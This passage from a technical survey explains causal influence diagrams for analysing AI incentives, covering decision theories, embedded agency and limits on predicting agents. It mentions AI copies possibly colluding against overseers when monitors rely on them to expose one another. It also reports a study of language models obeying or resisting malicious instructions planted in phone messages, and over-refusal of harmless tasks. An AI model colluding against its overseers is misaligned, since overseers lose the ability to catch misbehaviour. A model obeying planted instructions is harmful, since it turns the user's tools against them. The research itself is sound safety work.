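Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analyst can trust the graphical criteria only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. Both examples violate this condition. The mechanism for predicted clicks is not a decision rule, but it depends on how posts change opinions. Christiano's diagram shows the actor as a chance node, but how the actor chooses depends on the critic's rule. Hammond and colleagues build the condition into their definition of a mechanised game, which allows arrows between mechanisms only if they point to decision rules.

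Many physical processes meet the condition. The relationship between altitude and air temperature, for example, stays the same across countries with different altitudes. The condition is more doubtful for anything fitted to data, because the fitted part will change if the process generating the data changes. MONA's approval reward, for instance, has no arrow from later outcomes. But if the overseer kept revising what to approve after seeing the results of earlier episodes, the approval could come to favour the first steps of a scheme that had worked. The diagram for a single episode would not show this.

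A modeller can check for such dependence by asking, for each chance and utility node, whether its mechanism would change if the mechanism of another part of the environment changed and everything had time to adapt. If so, the absence of a path in the ordinary diagram does not rule out the behaviour the designers are worried about. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work to develop criteria that allow for dependent mechanisms.

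### The choice of variables

The experiments can show how the variables in a given set are related, but the modeller has to choose which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the consequences of this choice with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes the thermometer the utility, as if the designer wanted it for its own sake.

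All three descriptions are reasonable, but they could lead to different conclusions about an agent's goals. If we left clicks out of the original recommender's graph, the user's opinion would become the utility node. Polarising users would then appear to be the recommender's ultimate goal, although it would lose its incentive to polarise them if this stopped producing clicks.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that the modeller knows how to measure and set. The possible values of each should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. They also warn against confusing variables with mechanisms. An earlier diagram represented an agent whose actions a person could override. In it, the agent's policy was a decision node with an information link from the override. The way overrides work affects which policy the agent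 learns, but a reader could take the link to mean that the agent sees each override before it acts.

### Diagrams drafted by language models

Language models can now draft influence diagrams of their own tasks. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had models do this before operating a phone, running code or using other tools. The model receives the user's instructions and a list of available actions, and builds a diagram by calling functions based on the PyCID program. It labels each utility node as either helpfulness or safety. The software then adds the diagram to the model's prompt as text, and the model can revise the diagram after each step.

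In one task, the user asked the model to share the most recent message on a phone, which contained a verification code. When given an ordinary safety prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote that it should not share sensitive information and then shared the message anyway. When given a diagram with a utility node for privacy violations, it asked the user for consent first.

Hahm and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and compared the method with existing safety prompts. With GPT-4o, the refusal rate for risky or harmful tasks rose by 54 percentage points to 80% on a phone benchmark, by 16 points to 47% on a coding benchmark, and by 13 points to 87% on a benchmark of explicitly harmful requests. Most of the gain on the phone tasks came from revising the diagram. Without revisions, GPT-4o refused only 37% of the risky tasks, because many risks became apparent only after it opened a message or an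 app. On the coding tasks, where the dangerous code was usually in the request, revisions made almost no difference.

The method roughly tripled the cost of each action and made the models less useful on some harmless tasks. How well it works also depends on the model that draws the diagram. In ten phone tasks where a message or post contained malicious instructions, GPT-4o resisted the instructions in seven with the diagram and one without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted them in one with the diagram and none without it. The malicious instructions sometimes caused Gemini to add incorrect nodes to its diagram.

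These results are good evidence that drawing a diagram can help a model notice the consequences of its actions, but not that the diagrams are correct. The software checks for cycles, disconnected parts and similar faults, but it cannot verify whether an arrow corresponds to a real influence. The utility nodes also represent the goals the model should have according to its instructions, which may differ from those its training has led it to pursue.

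### From a causal graph to a diagram

A modeller who already has a causal graph can derive part of the influence diagram from it. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule for where to put the utility nodes. He defines the value of $x$ given $y$ as what $x$ adds once $y$ is already present:

$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$$

His principle is that once we know a variable's direct effects, the value it adds does not depend on anything else in the graph, except possibly its own causes. To build the diagram, the modeller identifies the variables that have value beyond that of their effects. Each one gets a utility node, with arrows into it from the variable and its direct effects.

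In Vassend's main example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and both affect the patient's welfare and length of stay in hospital. Length of stay also affects welfare. If all four outcomes matter in themselves, the diagram needs four utility nodes. The node for symptom relief's utility has arrows from symptom relief, length of stay and welfare. The antibiotic has no utility node because it matters only through its effects.

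The rule requires the causal graph to include every shared effect of the variables in it. For example, someone might think the value of drinking orange juice is unrelated to a medicine they are taking, then learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. The modeller would have to add the side effect to the graph, but would need to reassess only the values of the side effect and its direct causes. The method makes such corrections easier, but it does not help the modeller find missing effects.

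A language model could suggest missing variables and arrows, but Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that an AI agent's suggestions are not causal evidence. Their paper covers methods that infer causal graphs from data, not influence diagrams. An arrow suggested by a language model may reflect the data, a common belief in the model's training text, the wording of the prompt or a mechanism the model made up, and these sources are hard to tell apart once the arrow is in the graph. Zheng and colleagues would let AI agents inspect data, explain methods and provide background knowledge, but would add a suggested arrow only if a user or an expert explicitly adopted it as an assumption.

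This restriction matters more when designers want to show that a system has no incentive to manipulate its users than when a diagram is only used to flag possible risks to a model. Showing that there is no incentive depends on missing arrows, and a language model may have left an arrow out because it missed a real influence. When the diagram only flags risks, a spurious arrow may just lead to an unnecessary request for consent.

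## Decision nodes and the embedded agency objection

Even when every arrow in the diagram is correct, the decision node differs from the other nodes because it has no mechanism of its own. The analyst can therefore assign it any policy, which treats the agent as free to use its observations in any way. The analysis also assumes that how the agent chooses affects the world only through the option it picks.

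### Acts without causes

Shachter and Heckerman build on Leonard Savage, who in 1954 divided decision problems into acts, states of the world and consequences. The decision maker fully controls the act but has no control over the state, and the act and state together determine the consequence. For the party host, the location is the act, the weather is the state, and how the party goes is the consequence. This scheme cannot represent a state of the world that depends on how the host makes decisions.

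Judea Pearl distinguishes between viewing behaviour as caused and viewing it as chosen. To an observer, a person's action is an effect of their beliefs and circumstances, and therefore evidence about both. A neighbour who sees the host carrying chairs into the garden can infer that the forecast is probably good. An intervention represents the point of view of the host, who is still deciding, and discards this evidence. Fernandes's *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* bases an account of causation on the point of view of someone deciding. It holds that causal relations are the evidential relations people need when they decide on one thing in order to achieve another.

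Critics call such a decision node *Cartesian*, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is a different substance from the physical world. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes such an agent as "outside" its environment, with actions that come from outside the model. This separation is hard to maintain for an AI system, because it is a computer program that people and other programs may be able to copy, read or edit.

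### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold in his head every game he could be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she is trying to change and is made of the same materials as the rest of it.

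An influence diagram fits Alexei well. It may fail for Emmy in several ways:

- The world may contain copies of her, or others who can predict what she will do.
- Events, including her own actions, may change how she makes decisions.
- She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it.
- Nothing in the world marks where she ends and her environment begins, so the modeller has to choose where to draw the line.

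These problems overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, and it is then unclear whether the agent controls one body or several.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant also ask what it means for Emmy to choose at all, since her choice is just another fact about the world. They give the example of an agent that can take either \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. If the agent knows its own program, it may work out that it will take the \$10. The probability that it takes the \$5 is then 0, and calculating the expected utility of taking the \$5 by conditioning on that choice means dividing zero by zero.

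An agent that relies on logic can do worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. It takes the \$5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise it takes the \$10. Now consider this statement:

> If I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing.

If the agent found a proof of this, it would take the \$5. The first half would then be true, because the agent would get \$5. The second half would also be true, because in logic an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and since the agent can prove this, Löb's theorem implies that the statement has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the \$5.

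Someone using an influence diagram avoids the problem by trying out both policies and finding that one pays \$5 and the other \$10. Demski and Garrabrant agree that the right answer is easy to see from outside. But they point out that swapping one agent for another requires first dividing the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the difficulty. Emmy would have to make that division from the inside.

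The embedded agency objection is a serious problem for a theory of how agents should reason, but much less serious for incentive analysis, because the analyst is outside the system and developers can train several agents and run each in the same situation. The analysis requires the agent to end up with the better option, as people do when someone offers them a choice of \$5 or \$10, but not to reason with the analyst's diagram. However, this reply works only if swapping one agent for another leaves the rest of the world unchanged.

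### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, replacing the agent with a different one changes what is in a box. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque box contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if they predicted that the agent would take only that box.

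MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent the problem with a graph that includes nodes for mechanisms. Let $D$ be the choice, $P$ the prediction and $U$ the winnings, with a tilde over each mechanism. The graph contains two routes from the agent's decision rule to its winnings:

$$\tilde{D} \to D \to U \qquad\qquad \tilde{D} \to \tilde{P} \to P \to U$$

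Intervening on the choice cuts the arrow from $\tilde{D}$ to $D$ and does not change the prediction. If the opaque box is full with probability $p$, taking it alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$, and taking both boxes is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. Taking both is therefore better by \$1,000, whatever $p$ is.

An intervention on the decision rule affects the winnings by both routes. The expected winnings from a rule of taking one box are

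$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000$$

and those from a rule of taking both are

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

The two calculations correspond to different experiments. If an experimenter waited until the predictor had filled the boxes and then assigned choices at random, the agents who took both would earn \$1,000 more on average. If the experimenter assigned decision rules at random before the prediction, the agents with the one-box rule would be far richer. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about an agent that learns by occasionally trying a random action. Suppose the agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A single random theft might not hurt its chances, because the interviewer could not have predicted it, but the agent would lose the job if it had a policy of stealing.

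An ordinary influence diagram for Newcomb's problem is Choice → Winnings ← Prediction. The modeller has to give Prediction a single probability distribution, although the probability that the predictor predicts one box is 0.99 under the one-box policy and 0.01 under the two-box policy. The diagram has no path from Choice to Prediction, so by the path criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the prediction. Yet switching from the two-box policy to the one-box policy gains \$980,000 through the prediction and loses \$1,000 through the choice. The criterion fails here because the predictor's mechanism depends on the agent's decision rule, which violates the condition Kenton and colleagues set for relying on the criterion.

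### A rule that pays off through someone else's reaction

The same structure can arise without an extraordinary predictor. Kenton and colleagues describe two agents. The first can affect only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects both agents' utilities.

Suppose a bakery sends a café either fresh or stale pastries, which cost the bakery the same. The café has to order before it sees them. It gains 1 from fresh pastries, loses 1 from stale ones and gets 0 if it does not order. The bakery earns 5 from each order. Once the café has ordered, the bakery earns 5 whatever it sends. But if the café learns the bakery's habits, a rule of sending fresh pastries is worth 5 per day, and a rule of sending stale ones is worth nothing. Writing $A$ for the bakery's choice and $B$ for the café's, the bakery's rule affects its income $U_A$ along this path:

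$$\tilde{A} \to \tilde{B} \to B \to U_A$$

Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent does not exploit the effect of its own policy on other agents, so their discovery procedure mislabels the bakery's choice and income as chance nodes. They leave open which agents would learn to exploit this effect, which probably depends on how the agents are trained. If each choice were credited only with that day's income, the bakery would have no reason to prefer fresh pastries. If the designers tried several policies, gave the café time to adapt to each, and kept the most profitable, they would select one that sends fresh pastries.

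### Decision theories as operations on a graph

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an option by intervening on the act, so it recommends taking both. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes CDT as the standard academic theory, but objects that it scores poorly on problems like Newcomb's, where high scores are possible. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) conditions on the act. Taking one box is good evidence that the predictor expected it, so EDT recommends taking one. Conditioning requires a probability for each choice, which an influence diagram does not supply. MacDermott and colleagues therefore give the decision node a probability distribution, and note that their graphs are not influence diagrams.

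*Functional decision theory* (FDT) intervenes on the decision rule. Writing $o$ for what the agent has observed, the three theories calculate:

$$\text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(D=d),\, o] \qquad \text{EDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d,\, o] \qquad \text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}[U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$$

The last formula does not contain $o$. FDT is *updateless*, meaning that it chooses the best rule for all situations without taking into account what the agent has seen. This matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box if and only if the agent is likely to take it alone *on seeing it full*. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, since their choice gives no further evidence about the contents. The predictor expects this, so they usually find the second box empty and win \$11,000 on average. An agent that would leave the \$1,000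 behind on seeing the million wins \$990,010 on average, including the \$1,000 it takes in the 1% of cases where the second box is empty. CDT and EDT agents would commit to this rule beforehand if they could.

When two copies of the same program play a game, changing the decision rule can mean changing it in one copy or in both. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each copy can cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for either copy whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If we change the rule in one copy and hold the other fixed, the best rule is to defect. If we change it in both, the best rule is to cooperate, and this is the kind of change FDT uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), describe it as an intervention on a logical fact about the decision function instead of a physical fact about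 the agent's body.

MacDermott and colleagues also consider an updateless form of CDT, which intervenes on this one agent's rule. The table compares it with the other theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
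| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Adding a node for the decision rule therefore lets the modeller represent a predictor that responds to the rule, but determining how copies affect each other also requires knowing the effects of a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to discover these effects from observation or experiment. For analysing machine learning systems, they suggest an updateless form of EDT as an adequate substitute, because it needs only ordinary probabilities.

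The choice of decision theory could matter for safety. Some proposals rely on several AI systems to expose one another's misbehaviour, which amounts to mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. If the systems are copies that reason as functional decision theory (FDT) recommends, they might instead cooperate with one another against their overseers.

### Accurate predictions without an arrow from the rule

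*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT with a series of cases that leads up to Newcomb's problem. In the first, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The paper takes it as generally agreed that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, as CDT recommends. In the second, the lesion affects the person's decision rule instead of their desires. The third is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is the same for every participant, and the fourth is the standard version. The paper challenges opponents of CDT to say where in the series the right answer changes.

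The paper also argues that FDT should recommend smoking in the second case. One-boxers often ask defenders of CDT, "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" The paper presents a realistic version of Newcomb's problem in which, it argues, this question would be just as awkward for defenders of FDT.

The second case is a fork, in which the lesion causes both the rule and the cancer, so intervening on the rule does not remove the lesion. A prediction could also be accurate because of a common cause. For example, if a company's AI systems nearly always take one box, a predictor could be accurate by knowing only which company trained the system. Changing the rule in one system would not change the prediction about it, so taking both boxes would earn \$1,000 more even under an intervention on the rule. If the predictor had read the system's program, the one-box rule would be better. A 99% success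 rate fits both graphs, so the modeller needs to know how the predictor works.

An incentive analyst needs to know which decision theory best describes the system, but does not have to decide which theory is rational. MacDermott and colleagues hope that mechanised graphs will extend incentive analysis to agents that do not follow CDT, but they do not derive new criteria for those agents.

### When events change the decision rule

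Suppose a delivery robot chooses a route and later chooses which of two parcels to hand over. Handing over the right one is worth 10. A short route is worth an extra 3, but it passes a magnet that damages the robot's program, after which the robot picks a parcel at random.

A diagram with a decision node for each choice leads to the wrong prediction. The analyst solves the second decision first and finds that the robot should hand over the right parcel whichever route it took. The short route then appears to be worth 3 + 10 = 13, compared with 10 for the long one. The short route is actually worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, so a robot that knew about the magnet would take the long route.

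The modeller can correct this by redrawing the second choice as a chance node that depends on the condition of the program. The diagrams of reward tampering used a similar method. But the modeller has to foresee the damage, and the first choice is still a decision node, even though somebody could have tampered with the program before the robot set out.

An agent might also change its own program deliberately, to become more capable. Demski and Garrabrant argue that to an embedded agent, its future self is just another part of the environment. Keeping its goals as it learns is then much the same problem as building a successor that shares them. If the successor is more intelligent, the agent cannot predict exactly what the successor will do. People face a mild version of this problem when they plan a route through a new city and leave the details to their later selves.

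Solving an influence diagram backwards from the last decision assumes that the agent can already calculate what its later self will do in every situation, which requires more than trusting that later self. As of 2019, formal results on trusting a more capable successor covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a satisfactory outcome instead of the best one.

### Where the agent ends

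Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent always depends on choices made by the observer. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They then argue that each of these properties is relative to a choice:

- The boundary around a person with a stick could include the stick or leave it out.
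- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables are in the causal model.
- Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. The observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.
- A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, since it responds differently to different inputs. It is not adaptive if only a change in the policy itself counts.

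Where the analyst draws the boundary between an agent and its environment can change the results of incentive analysis. Suppose a neural network chooses actions using images from a camera. If the whole network is the agent, the agent observes the image. If only the last few layers are the agent, the image is an unobserved chance node, and the agent observes a summary of it produced by the earlier layers. If that summary leaves out useful details, the image has positive value of information, even though the physical system is the same.

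These choices seem less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues claim. Once an experimenter has chosen a set of variables, the tests of Kenton and colleagues can distinguish a broken thermostat from a mouse that adapts when someone moves the cheese. Some descriptions also predict behaviour better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that analysts could use predictive power to choose between them. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a proof of their claim to future work. Still, the argument gives analysts a good reason to state the boundary they assume and to check whether a conclusion depends on it.

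### Cartesian frames

One way to compare boundaries is to write each of them as a table. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a *Cartesian frame* as a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that combines one of each to give a possible world in $W$:

$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

The agent's options are the rows of the table, and the environment's possible states are the columns. A party host who knows nothing about the weather has two rows, outdoors and indoors, and two columns, sun and rain. A host who will see the weather first has two more rows, one for going outdoors only in sun and one for going outdoors only in rain.

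A Cartesian frame needs no information links, because the agent's options determine what it observes. The agent *observes* a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. The host with four rows observes the weather, and the host with two does not. An agent *controls* a fact if one of its options guarantees that the fact is true and another guarantees that it is false. Both hosts control the location.

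Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact if the environment has at least one option. Influence diagrams impose a similar restriction by ruling out cycles, so the host could not learn, before choosing the location, whether the guests would get wet.

The framework also allows the boundary between agent and environment to move. Suppose Ann chooses where to hold a party and Ben chooses whether to have a barbecue. If we treat the pair as the agent, it controls whether there is an outdoor barbecue. If we move Ben's choice into the environment, Ann can prevent an outdoor barbecue but cannot guarantee one. Garrabrant and colleagues call Ann a *subagent* of the pair. The same approach can represent one agent before and after it makes a commitment, since the commitment leaves it with fewer options.

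This partly answers the objection that the modeller chooses the boundary. An analyst can use the frames to derive what an agent observes and controls, and to compare different boundaries, but each frame still assumes a particular boundary. The frames also assume free choice, so they do not explain how Emmy can choose when her choice is a fact about the world.

The frames also do not solve the problem of predictors. Newcomb's problem becomes a table with two rows for the agent's choice and two columns for whether the opaque box is full. The table includes all four combinations, even the two that an accurate predictor makes rare. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to future work.

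### A world larger than the agent

The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of observations. An agent with two options and 20 yes-or-no observations can face $2^{20}$, or about a million, different situations. It therefore has $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ deterministic policies, a number with more than 300,000 digits. An analyst can apply the graphical criteria without comparing all these policies, but the criteria describe an agent that has somehow found the best one.

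The agent also needs an adequate model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, to show how much the standard theory assumes. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives less weight to those it has evidence against. No computer program could carry out AIXI's calculations, so AIXI has more computing power than any environment it considers.

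An agent that learns by ruling out hypotheses needs the truth to be among them from the start. Otherwise, the agent may still predict its observations fairly well, but its beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and it may get the causal structure of the world wrong.

A complete model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difficulty to mapping a road still being built by people who will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, so that no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows.

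Adding a node for the decision rule or redrawing the boundary does not make the agent's model more accurate. An outside analyst might have a correct diagram, but the agent will act on its own model, which is smaller and may be wrong.

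## Predicting an agent that acts on its own learned model

Predicting an agent with imperfect beliefs requires two diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* distinguishes the *objective* model $\mathcal{M}^*$, which describes how the environment works, from the *subjective* model $\mathcal{M}^A$, which describes how the agent believes it works. In one example, a football referee decides whether a player is offside after hearing from the linesmen. The linesmen are always right, so the objective diagram has an arrow from Offside to Report. But the referee suspects them of taking bribes and thinks their reports depend only on which team they want to win, so the subjective diagram lacks this arrow. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, the referee rules it offside.

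The report has value of information in the objective diagram, and an optimal referee would respond to it, but it is nonrequisite in the subjective diagram. The referee does what is best according to the subjective diagram, so that diagram predicts the decision. In general, an agent that is optimal for its own model has the incentives of that model. According to Everitt and colleagues, an advantage of incentive analysis is that it does not require a full understanding of a system's internal workings. This advantage is smaller if the analyst has to find out which diagram the system has learned.

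One diagram may be enough if the agent is merely uncertain. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, add hidden nodes for the unknown parameters of the environment and the reward function, and use a probability distribution over these nodes to represent the agent's uncertainty. This would not work for the suspicious referee, who confidently believes something false.

### A missing path and an imaginary one

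An agent's learned model can omit a causal path that the agent is using. In the earlier recommender example, the polarising post gets more clicks than the neutral one (0.9 per user against 0.6) only because it changes users' opinions. Suppose the recommender has learned how often users click on each post, but in its model polarising posts get more clicks because they are more interesting, and the change in opinion is a side effect. The diagram of this model has arrows from Posts to Opinion and from Posts to Clicks, but none from Opinion to Clicks.

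The objective diagram has a path from Posts through Opinion to Clicks, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion, while the recommender's own diagram does not. The recommender still polarises users, because the polarising post gets more clicks in both models. The two diagrams lead to different predictions only if something stops opinions from changing. An agent with the correct model would then switch to the neutral post, whereas the recommender would keep expecting a click rate of 0.9 from the polarising post until new data corrected its model.

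An agent can also act on a causal path that exists only in its own model. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for holiday sales that might have happened anyway. Suppose sales bring in 10 in December and 4 in every other month, whether or not the firm advertises, and a campaign costs 1. The objective diagram has no path from Advertising to Sales, so an analyst who used it would predict that the firm does not advertise. The firm's own diagram has an arrow from Advertising to Sales and no node for the season. The firm therefore compares December with the other months, concludes that the campaign raises sales by 6, and pays for another one.

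The firm's mistake depends on its policy. If it moved its one yearly campaign to June, average sales would be 4 in the month with a campaign and 50 / 11 ≈ 4.5 in the months without one. The same diagram would then imply that advertising reduces sales. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) analyses decision makers who, like this firm, fit a wrong graph to accurate long-run data. It uses Spiegler's concept of a *personal equilibrium*, a policy that is optimal given the beliefs it produces. For a firm that can afford one campaign a year, a December campaign is a personal equilibrium and a June campaign is not.

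Economists have studied several causes of such errors. In *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023), an action has no effect on an outcome, and each person's causal model includes only the variables that person has data on. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) starts without knowing the true causal model and revises its beliefs by intervening and observing some of the results. Such an agent's incentives change as it learns. As Ambuehl and colleagues note, economic work on mistaken causal models is still mostly theoretical.

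Imaginary paths are the more serious problem for safety arguments, because designers rely on the absence of a path to show that an agent has no reason to do something. For example, a recommender might have learned its model of the world before its designers changed the reward to predicted clicks. It could still believe that polarising users raises its score, and polarise them even though doing so no longer has that effect.

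### Grounding

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an analyst can predict if the agent's model is right about the training environment but otherwise unknown. They consider agents whose choices fit some structural causal model. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to that model, but make no claim about how the system works inside.

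An agent is *grounded* in an environment if it is right about the effects of its decisions there. Writing $\mathcal{M}$ for the environment, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ for the agent's model and $v$ for the values of all the variables, this means that

$$P^{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}(v \mid do(D = d)) = P^{\mathcal{M}}(v \mid do(D = d))$$

for every decision $d$. The mistaken recommender is grounded, because it is right about the opinions and clicks that follow each post. The firm is not, because it is wrong about what would happen if it cancelled the December campaign. Bellot and colleagues consider grounding a reasonable assumption for an agent that has had reinforcement learning in the environment in question.

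The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, also affects recovery. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the analyst can tell apart. After training, the AI will treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The table shows which treatments would work for each type in training, and which would work with the second drug under two possible models.

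| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Either | Either | Either |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Both models give exactly these results, and they also agree on how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery occurs. An AI with either model is therefore grounded. But once the second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1, the models disagree about the best treatment:

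| | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |

If model 1 is true and the AI has learned model 2, it will switch to a treatment that works for 20% of patients instead of 80%. The analyst could not have foreseen this from the AI's training record, because the models differ only about patients whose blood pressure was 0 in training, and nobody has seen what happens when those patients' blood pressure is changed.

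### When an analyst can rule out a decision

An analyst who doesn't know the agent's model may still be able to show that one decision would be worse than another in every model that fits the training data. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the analyst can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if only one decision remains.

Suppose the utility $Y$ is 0 or 1, the agent observes nothing before choosing, and somebody will set $Z$ to $z$. Bellot and colleagues' first theorem then implies that the analyst can rule out $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

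$$P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) \;>\; P_{d^*}(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_{d^*}(Z \neq z)$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution in training when the agent chooses $d$. The left side is the worst case for $d$. It counts the successes in cases where $Z$ was already $z$, and assumes that $d$ would fail in all the others. The right side is the best case for $d^*$, which assumes that it would succeed in all the others. If the worst case for $d$ beats the best case for $d^*$, every grounded agent will avoid $d^*$. Otherwise, the training data leave open whether the agent considers $d^*$ the better choice. If the agent does observe something before choosing, a similar test applies to each possible observation.

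In the medical example, B's worst case is 0.4 and A's best case is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the AI could believe that B is worse than A by as much as 0.4. A's worst case is 0.2 and B's best case is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so it could also believe that A is worse than B by as much as 0.8. The AI's estimate of B's advantage over A therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data the range would be −1 to 1, so the data narrow it but do not rule out either treatment.

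If the treatments do not affect blood pressure, the test can succeed only if more than half of the patients had a blood pressure of 1 in training. The share here was 40%, so no pattern of recoveries could have made the AI predictable. Suppose the share had been 80%, with A still working for half of the patients with a blood pressure of 1 and B for all of them. B's worst case would be 0.8 and A's best case 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the analyst could rule out A.

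### What makes the agent more or less predictable

If the AI is also grounded in environments where some of the relevant variables are fixed, the analyst can use whichever environments give the tightest bounds. For example, data from patients on a fixed diet could be useful for analysing a change that fixes both diet and blood pressure, even if nobody had controlled those patients' blood pressure.

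Knowing the causal structure can also help. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, the results for patients who already had a blood pressure of 1 would apply to everyone. That would give 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version of this assumption, which has to hold only once another variable is known, narrows the range. The agent's model must also satisfy the assumption, so the analyst would have to tell the agent about it or have evidence that the agent had learned it.

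The following table shows how the limits in the medical example change when the analyst can assume less. Each figure is the lowest advantage the stated treatment could have in the AI's model.

| Situation | Treatment B | Treatment A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, everyone's blood pressure set to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
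| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that indicates health in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Exact grounding, older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Exact grounding, unknown change to how blood pressure arises | −1 | −1 |

The second row is an estimate from random sampling. The proxy in the third row allows for an AI whose utility differs somewhat from the one its designers measure. With no assumption about how the two utilities are related, both figures would be −1. The last row is an instance of a general theorem. If the agent knows that a variable's mechanism has changed but the change could be anything, no amount of training data can rule out any decision. The figures for older patients are better for B because the AI and the analyst know how common each blood pressure is in the new population. The test behind these figures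 is not tight, so the AI could be more predictable than they indicate.

An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. The analyst can then rule out a decision only if another one beats it by more than the smallest difference the agent reliably notices.

These bounds show what an analyst can guarantee, which may be much less than they could guess correctly. The bounds allow for every grounded model, however contrived, but real training probably makes some models much more likely than others. Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorems with calculations but do not test them on trained systems. Still, their results are a strong objection to treating a good training record as proof of how an agent will behave after its environment changes.

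### The agent's view of fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask what an analyst could learn about whether an agent believes its decisions are fair. They compare the utility the agent expects from a decision about someone with the utility it would expect if that person had belonged to a different group. The earlier test for counterfactual fairness was instead whether the *decision* would have changed.

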